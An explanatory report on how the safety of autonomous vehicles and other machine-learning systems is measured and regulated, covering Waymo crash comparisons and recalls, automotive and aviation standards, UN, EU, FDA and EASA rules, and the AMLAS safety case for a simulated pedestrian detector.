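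Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, which covered 271 million miles in five areas by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95%. These figures imply about three such crashes for Waymo and about 58 for human drivers.

Insurance claims are another measure. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo has collaborated on research with the reinsurer Swiss Re.

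| Analysis | Outcome | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, 50 million miles | Police-reportable crashes | 68% | 60% to 76% |
| Waymo, 271 million miles | Serious injury or worse | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Waymo, 271 million miles | Any airbag deployed | 82% | 78% to 86% |
| Liability claims, 25.3 million miles | Property damage | 88% | Not calculated |
| Liability claims, 25.3 million miles | Bodily injury | 92% | Not calculated |

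The intervals are approximate and are calculated from the reported rates and counts. They assume that crashes are independent and that the human rate is exact, so they account for chance variation but not for error from an unsuitable benchmark. The insurance study also compared Waymo with newer cars that have modern driver assistance and found reductions almost as large, at 86% and 90%. The advantage is therefore unlikely to come mainly from comparing new cars with old ones.

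The percentages differ partly because they measure different outcomes. A minor crash in which another driver hits a stopped robotaxi may count as police-reportable but not lead to a liability claim against Waymo. Reporting also differs, since many minor crashes involving human drivers are never reported to the police. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two earlier studies by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo. In the first, which covered 7.1 million miles, police-reported crashes were 55% lower and crashes with any reported injury were 80% lower. The second covered 56.7 million miles, divided crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at junctions.

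The overall reduction does not apply everywhere. In the IIHS study, Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers in one city, Austin. If few of the miles came from Austin, chance could explain the higher rate, but the average from the other cities can't rule out a real problem there. Waymo has also said that its human benchmark is for surface streets, so the comparison provides little evidence about freeways.

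Waymo's cars have still not driven far enough for a reliable comparison of deaths with human drivers. At the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about three deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles. Those miles are good evidence that Waymo's way of developing and operating its cars has led to fewer crashes so far, but weaker evidence about the latest release, because they were driven with a long series of software versions.

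### Closed lanes, police officers and school buses

A driving system can repeatedly behave dangerously without crashing, so a low crash rate does not rule out such behaviour. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) reports that six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix in April 2026. Waymo then restricted freeway driving until it had put other precautions in place. After that, on 18 May, seven other Waymo cars drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo attributed the behaviour to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and all of Waymo's driverless vehicles had the new software by 29 June.

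The problem returned in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports from the new recall documents that Waymo cars had eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), a spokesperson cited three cars that had entered a construction closure near Burlingame, and another that appeared to try to get past police who were slowing traffic. The spokesperson said these incidents came after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May events. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets.

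Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that one concerns cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Waymo said these events had caused no collisions or injuries and that it was still working on a remedy. The other recall concerns officers who direct traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software for this on 6 November. Rivers puts each recall at 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet.

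The crash studies could not have shown whether the June remedy worked, because they count crashes and Waymo reported none from the closed-lane events. Kilometres driven on open freeway don't test the remedy either. Evaluating it requires knowing how many closures the cars met and how many they entered, and the count of eleven incidents gives only the second number.

Waymo installed its school-bus remedy on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. In a letter published by NHTSA, Austin's school district listed 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five of them happened after Waymo had said, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. In one of the five, a student was still in the road when the car drove past. Some of these cars may not yet have had the full update, since the rollout was still under way.

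On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the defect. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after 17 November 2025. In at least one case, a human operator in Michigan had helped the car before it passed the bus, so the original software fault may not explain every violation. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, reports that it has its own inquiry into the school-bus incidents. Both agencies are also investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

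Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). This is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone records and reports it, and the cars meet fewer school buses when schools close for the summer. By the 3/n rule, supporting a claim that the cars wrongly pass fewer than one stopped school bus in 1,000 would take about 3,000 encounters without a violation, all with the current software. Waymo's cars could record every such encounter with their cameras, including those that nobody reports.

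## What standards and regulators require

Developers can choose among these testing methods unless a customer, an insurer or a government requires particular ones. Committees of engineers write standards, which are usually voluntary, and governments write binding regulations. Most of these documents require a developer to describe the conditions of use, collect suitable data and justify the remaining risk. Very few set a maximum failure rate for a neural network.

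### Standards for road vehicles

ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, covers harm from malfunctioning electronics and software. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (1 to 3), exposure (1 to 4, based on how often the dangerous situation arises) and controllability (1 to 3, where 3 means that drivers could hardly prevent the harm). The sum of these ratings determines the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower totals require only ordinary quality management.

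ISO 26262 has numerical limits for random hardware faults. At ASIL D, such faults should cause a dangerous failure less than once in 100 million hours. Software has no equivalent limit, because its faults come from design mistakes rather than wear or chance. For software, the standard instead recommends development and testing methods, which become more demanding as the ASIL rises. Borg and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that these methods include code inspection and code coverage, neither of which suits a neural network.

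ISO 26262 also requires independent reviews. At ASIL D, the reviewer must be independent of the department that did the work, but can belong to the same company.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken. Its subject is the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), meaning freedom from unreasonable risk due to a system's limited performance. A camera network that misses a pedestrian against a low sun is a typical case. The standard divides scenarios into four areas:

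| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The low-sun problem starts in Area 3 and moves to Area 2 once a test reveals it. Engineers can then improve the camera or exclude low sun from the operational design domain (ODD). Testers can check Area 2 scenario by scenario. For Area 3, they have to drive or simulate conditions that nobody chose for being dangerous, and argue that any hazardous scenarios they haven't found are rare enough.

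The developer defines "rare enough" by setting an acceptance criterion, then derives a testing target from it. Suppose a company accepts one injury from unnecessary braking per 100 million kilometres, and estimates that one unnecessary stop in 100 injures somebody. The car can therefore be allowed to brake unnecessarily once per million kilometres. By the 3/n rule, supporting that claim takes three million kilometres of representative driving without an unnecessary stop. If one stop in 20 actually causes an injury, the target should have been 15 million kilometres. An error in the assumed injury rate therefore changes the target as much as a proportional error in the acceptance criterion.

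ISO 21448 requires datasets to approximate the real world well, but Sahu and Carlan note that it gives no practical guidance on collecting them. They add that there is no generally accepted definition of adequate test data for a learned component.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is meant to fill some of this gap. According to Salako and Muhammad, it tailors and extends the two older standards for AI. Developers have to specify what a dataset must contain, analyse how gaps in it could lead to harm, and check the finished data against the specification. The document sets no general pass mark for coverage or accuracy. ISO can publish a PAS, or publicly available specification, with less international agreement than a full standard needs.

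UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products now in its third edition (2023), requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it. It lists many hazards and weak arguments to consider, such as test data that overlap with training data. After deployment, developers must also monitor indicators that could show a claim in the safety case to be false. The standard doesn't set a pass/fail level of safety.

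ISO/TS 5083 gives guidance on designing, testing and monitoring automated vehicles, according to BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems*. The guidance exempts systems that were already in operation or under development when it came out in 2025.

### Approval before sale

In the European Union, Japan and many other places, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before manufacturers can sell it. The EU has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. According to Regulation 2022/1426, such systems are too complex for performance tests alone, so manufacturers must also document that the systems are free of unreasonable risk to occupants and other road users.

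This regulation gives an indicative limit of one death in ten million hours of operation, based on accident data for existing transport. Manufacturers may use a different measure if they can justify it. At an average of 30 miles per hour, the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles equals about one death in three million hours, so the EU limit is roughly three times as strict. Supporting a claim to meet the EU limit with driving data alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or almost three and a half years for a thousand vehicles running day and night. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, has published guidance on setting such limits and showing that a system meets them.

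The United Nations has now written rules for wider use. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle forum approved them in June. There are two texts, because countries belong to different treaties:

- UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July. It will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object, so in December 2026 it was not yet in force.
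- Global Technical Regulation 26 is for members of a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each member is expected to start the process of incorporating it into national law, but can report that it is unable to do so.

According to meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system (its own arrangements for finding and controlling risks), its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The required level of safety is that of a "competent and careful" human driver, which still has to be defined in measurable terms.

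Regulation 185 explicitly requires test coverage. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the relevant paragraphs. Manufacturers must show how they found and selected scenarios for normal driving, critical situations and system failures. They must also state the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage". Assessors then check whether simulation, track tests and road tests together cover enough to support the safety case, including conditions at and beyond the ODD's boundaries.

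Coverage here refers to driving situations and the behaviour the vehicle demonstrated in them. The quoted paragraphs don't mention neurons. They also don't give a percentage, so a manufacturer has to propose a target and defend it.

Foretellix, which sells software for measuring this kind of coverage, says that miles driven are not evidence. The paragraphs it quotes do not go that far, since assessors combine real-world testing with two other kinds of evidence. Mileage is weak evidence of coverage when the driving conditions are not described, but representative miles are the most direct way to estimate a failure rate.

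The authority that grants an approval examines the evidence, usually with help from a specialist testing body, and other countries then accept the result. Consistency between authorities therefore matters, because a manufacturer could apply wherever it expects the easiest review. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes draft guidance meant to help authorities and manufacturers interpret the rules the same way. The draft was still expected to be restructured and refined before a meeting in September 2026.

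Different UN rules apply to cars whose drivers remain responsible. For systems that assist with steering and speed, the rules published on EUR-Lex combine an audit, physical tests and a check of whether the manufacturer's simulations are credible.

### Self-certification and recall

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and no agency approves a vehicle type before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can test vehicles afterwards, investigate defects and require a recall. The federal standards deal mainly with equipment and crash protection, and none covers how well an automated system drives overall. States can also require permits, as California does.

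This system lets a developer release an update without waiting for an authority, and it gives NHTSA evidence from real traffic. But NHTSA may get that evidence only after the software has put people in danger, as in Waymo's school-bus recall. Prior approval would have prevented that danger only if the assessor's tests had happened to trigger the fault.

Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, warned that if NHTSA added safety cases to this system, they could become "unreviewed self-attestations" unless somebody independent evaluated them. NHTSA already requires reports of certain crashes. The organisation also wants companies to report the miles their systems drive, because crash counts mean little without mileage.

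Congress has considered making safety cases a legal requirement through the SELF DRIVE Act, which would be the first federal law dedicated to the safety of automated vehicles (Sidley, *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). A House panel advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026 (Briceno, *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*, 2026). At a hearing on the draft, Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety objected that companies would not routinely have to submit their safety cases to the government (Smart Cities Dive).

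NHTSA also plans to define the driving abilities an automated vehicle needs and to set fixed tests to measure them. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, described the plan in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). He wants manufacturers to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle complies, and aims to finish the rules before the current presidential term ends. As of July 2026, the agency had not yet asked for public comment on them.

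### Aircraft

Aviation authorities approve safety-critical equipment before it flies. Developers follow a process that is stricter when a failure would be more serious, and for the most critical software it includes modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Authorities accept this process instead of expecting tests to demonstrate that software meets the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

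EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has developed an equivalent process for machine learning, called learning assurance. The second issue of its concept paper, published in March 2024, applies this process to systems that assist people or work with them. Developers specify the data they need, record how they collected and labelled it, control the training process and verify the trained model on separate data. They then check the model on the hardware that will run it.

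EASA calls a dataset complete if it sufficiently covers the whole operational design domain, and representative if its main characteristics are distributed as they will be in use. The two properties can conflict, because adding images of a rare condition, such as a snowy runway, makes a dataset more complete but less representative. Developers can reweight the results or use a separate dataset for each purpose.

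The concept paper also requires developers to quantify how far performance in use could fall short of measured performance. For a network tested on n independent, representative inputs that played no part in its training, a standard bound is

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With 10,000 inputs and δ = 5%, the second term is 1.2 percentage points. That may be useful for comparing models, but it is millions of times too coarse to support one failure in a billion. The rest of the argument has to come from the design of the aircraft, such as a conventional system that checks the network's output.

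These documents are not yet binding rules (EASA, 2026). EASA published proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and opened it for ten weeks of consultation. It adds coverage of more advanced automation and further techniques, including reinforcement learning. EASA had also formally proposed detailed specifications in November 2025. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, to apply them to each area of aviation, was due in 2026.

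The conference paper suggests questions for authorities to ask developers, such as how they chose their datasets and how they will detect declining performance after deployment. It also raises the question of what expertise and access to test evidence an authority itself needs. That may be the harder problem for a small regulator, which could receive complete documentation but have nobody able to judge the statistics.

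SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for aircraft equipment that uses machine learning. In August 2025, their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, later listed the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in mid-2027. Until the standard is published and the authorities accept it, developers have to agree with the authorities on suitable evidence for each project.

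### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many AI-based medical devices before sale. Companies bring most of these devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to ones already on sale. The comparison therefore depends on the existing product as well as on the new device's error rate.

In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommends test data that are independent of the training data and represent the intended patients, clinics and equipment. It also recommends that companies report uncertainty along with average performance, and show results for relevant groups of patients. This would help expose a network that had learned to recognise hospitals, like the pneumonia detector that Zech and colleagues trained. There is no general minimum for accuracy, because the harm from a missed case or a false alarm depends on the disease and on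 what doctors do next.

The FDA has a more developed process for handling software updates than most car regulators. In 2022 Congress allowed it to approve planned changes in advance, and the agency issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. A company submits a predetermined change control plan that lists the changes it expects to make, describes how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If an update stays within the plan and passes the tests in it, the company doesn't need a new application.

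For example, a company could plan to retrain an X-ray network on images from new scanners. The plan might require the new version to do at least as well as the old one on every scanner type, using fresh test images, and would specify what happens if the new version fails. The company has to choose those criteria before it sees the results, and the FDA can reject them. The guidance isn't legally binding, but a company that departs from it needs another way to convince the reviewers.

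### The EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 August 2024, but most of its duties start later. Systems count as high-risk if they have certain sensitive uses or are safety components of products that already need an outside assessment.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the training, validation and test data for a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Developers must also consider the place and setting where people will use the system. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and developers must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions. Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable. It also requires developers to test the system against metrics and probability thresholds that they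 have defined beforehand, but the Act doesn't supply the thresholds.

As passed, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to systems with listed sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of product-safety law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest.

The Act exempts products covered by vehicle and aviation approval laws from most of its provisions, so neither set of dates determines when the duties reach cars and aircraft. Instead, Articles 107 to 109 amend those laws so that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new technical rules under them. The existing approval authorities then check compliance. EASA presents its November 2025 specifications as a response to the high-risk requirements, so aviation has a detailed proposal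 for putting them into practice.

### How a safety case joins the evidence

A safety case must include an argument for why each piece of evidence supports a claim about the system. "The network found 96% of pedestrians" supports a claim about safety on a road only if the test images resemble that road, the labels are right and the rest of the car can safely handle the other 4%. Each of these conditions becomes a smaller claim that needs its own evidence.

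Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), which researchers at the University of York published in 2021, is a method for building this argument for one learned component. It has six stages:

1. Define the component's role and the safety requirements that the wider system places on it.
2. Turn those into requirements for performance and robustness that testers can measure.
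3. Specify the data, collect them and check them against the specification.
4. Choose, train and tune the model, and record the reasons for each choice.
5. Verify the model with data that its developers have not used.
6. Integrate it into the system and test it there.

Each AMLAS stage produces documents and part of the safety argument. Borg and colleagues published all 34 items that AMLAS prescribes as a complete safety case for the pedestrian detector in SMIRK, the simulated emergency-braking system. They also state that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

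The case starts from a system-level requirement to brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The data specification then covers relevance (images must show a road from a vehicle's point of view), completeness (the range of conditions in the ODD), accuracy (the labels) and balance (how the data represent different kinds of pedestrian).

The performance targets include these:

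- The detector must be at least 93% accurate for pedestrians within 80 metres.
- It may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- False alarms may occur in at most 0.1% of images within 80 metres.
- In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it may miss a pedestrian in at most one image.

The last target is stricter than it looks. A detector with an independent 7% chance of missing each image would fail it, because about 4% of five-image sequences would contain two or more misses. The target is also more relevant to braking, because a single missed image delays the car by only a tenth of a second.

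The detector met the first target on the test set. In the independent tests, however, its false alarm rate without the anomaly monitor was more than twice the permitted rate. The monitor is therefore essential to the argument, even though it increases misses. A reviewer who saw only the detector's accuracy would not have known how much the argument depended on the monitor.

Meeting these targets doesn't show that the car is safe enough, since it still hit the pedestrian in two of the simulated scenarios. AMLAS covers only the component, so a separate safety case for the whole vehicle would have to address speed, braking distance and the driver's reactions. The detector's safety case also can't support use on real roads, because all its evidence comes from a simulator.

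### Who chooses the threshold

Regulators have good reasons to prefer safety cases to one fixed threshold. A shuttle on a private road and a taxi in a crowded city face different hazards, so the same tests would be excessive for one or inadequate for the other. If manufacturers know the exact tests, they can also tune a system to pass them without improving it elsewhere. A safety case can also include evidence that no short test provides, such as how the company monitors its fleet. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the UN rules rely on a structured argument rather than a single "bright-line performance metric".

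The objection is that the developer then chooses what to measure and what counts as success. SMIRK's developers, for example, could truthfully report either complete pairwise coverage or coverage of about 1% of all combinations. Their detector also exceeds the 93% minimum overall, but would miss it if they counted only pedestrians at the edge of the frame.

Even an honest developer may have little basis for a threshold. Borg and colleagues took the 93% threshold from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance, then checked that it was workable for SMIRK. They are open about this, and it is reasonable for a demonstration, but it shows that a safety case can include a threshold nobody derived from an acceptable rate of injury.

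Fixed tests avoid this problem when the function is narrow. In 2024 NHTSA adopted a standard for automatic emergency braking, the function SMIRK performs. The standard includes set track tests in which a car must not touch a dummy pedestrian, and anyone with a track and the right equipment can repeat them. Passing doesn't show how often the system would fail on ordinary roads, so these tests work better as a minimum than as a replacement for the broader argument. Consumer Reports similarly wants safety cases in addition to enforceable standards.

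### How assessors judge a safety case

The flexible approach depends on assessors recognising weak arguments, but there is little direct evidence of how reliably they do. Few studies have given several assessors the same safety case and compared their verdicts. The best-documented failure comes from military aviation. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet a few years earlier.

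Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review concluded that the safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire. BAE Systems had presented the work as complete with more than 40% of the hazards still marked "open" and more than 30% "unclassified". The review found that the independent adviser, QinetiQ, had approved the work without properly checking it. Many of those involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this.

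The Nimrod case involved fuel and hot pipes, which engineers understand much better than neural networks. It shows that appointing an independent assessor isn't enough if that person doesn't examine the evidence. One case can't show how often this happens, and accident investigations don't cover the safety cases that assessors rightly rejected.

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) looked for faulty reasoning in safety arguments for real systems and used the examples they found to draw up a taxonomy of common fallacies for reviewers to check against. With a neural network, one such mistake would be to conclude that a detector works at night because it passed a large test set, without checking how many of the images were dark.

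Some researchers have proposed calculating overall confidence in an argument from the strength of each part. Graydon and Holloway (2017) reviewed these techniques and found they could produce implausible results. Supporters had usually offered an illustrative example instead of an experiment or a comparison with past systems. Graydon and Holloway therefore recommended further validation before anyone used such a figure to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.
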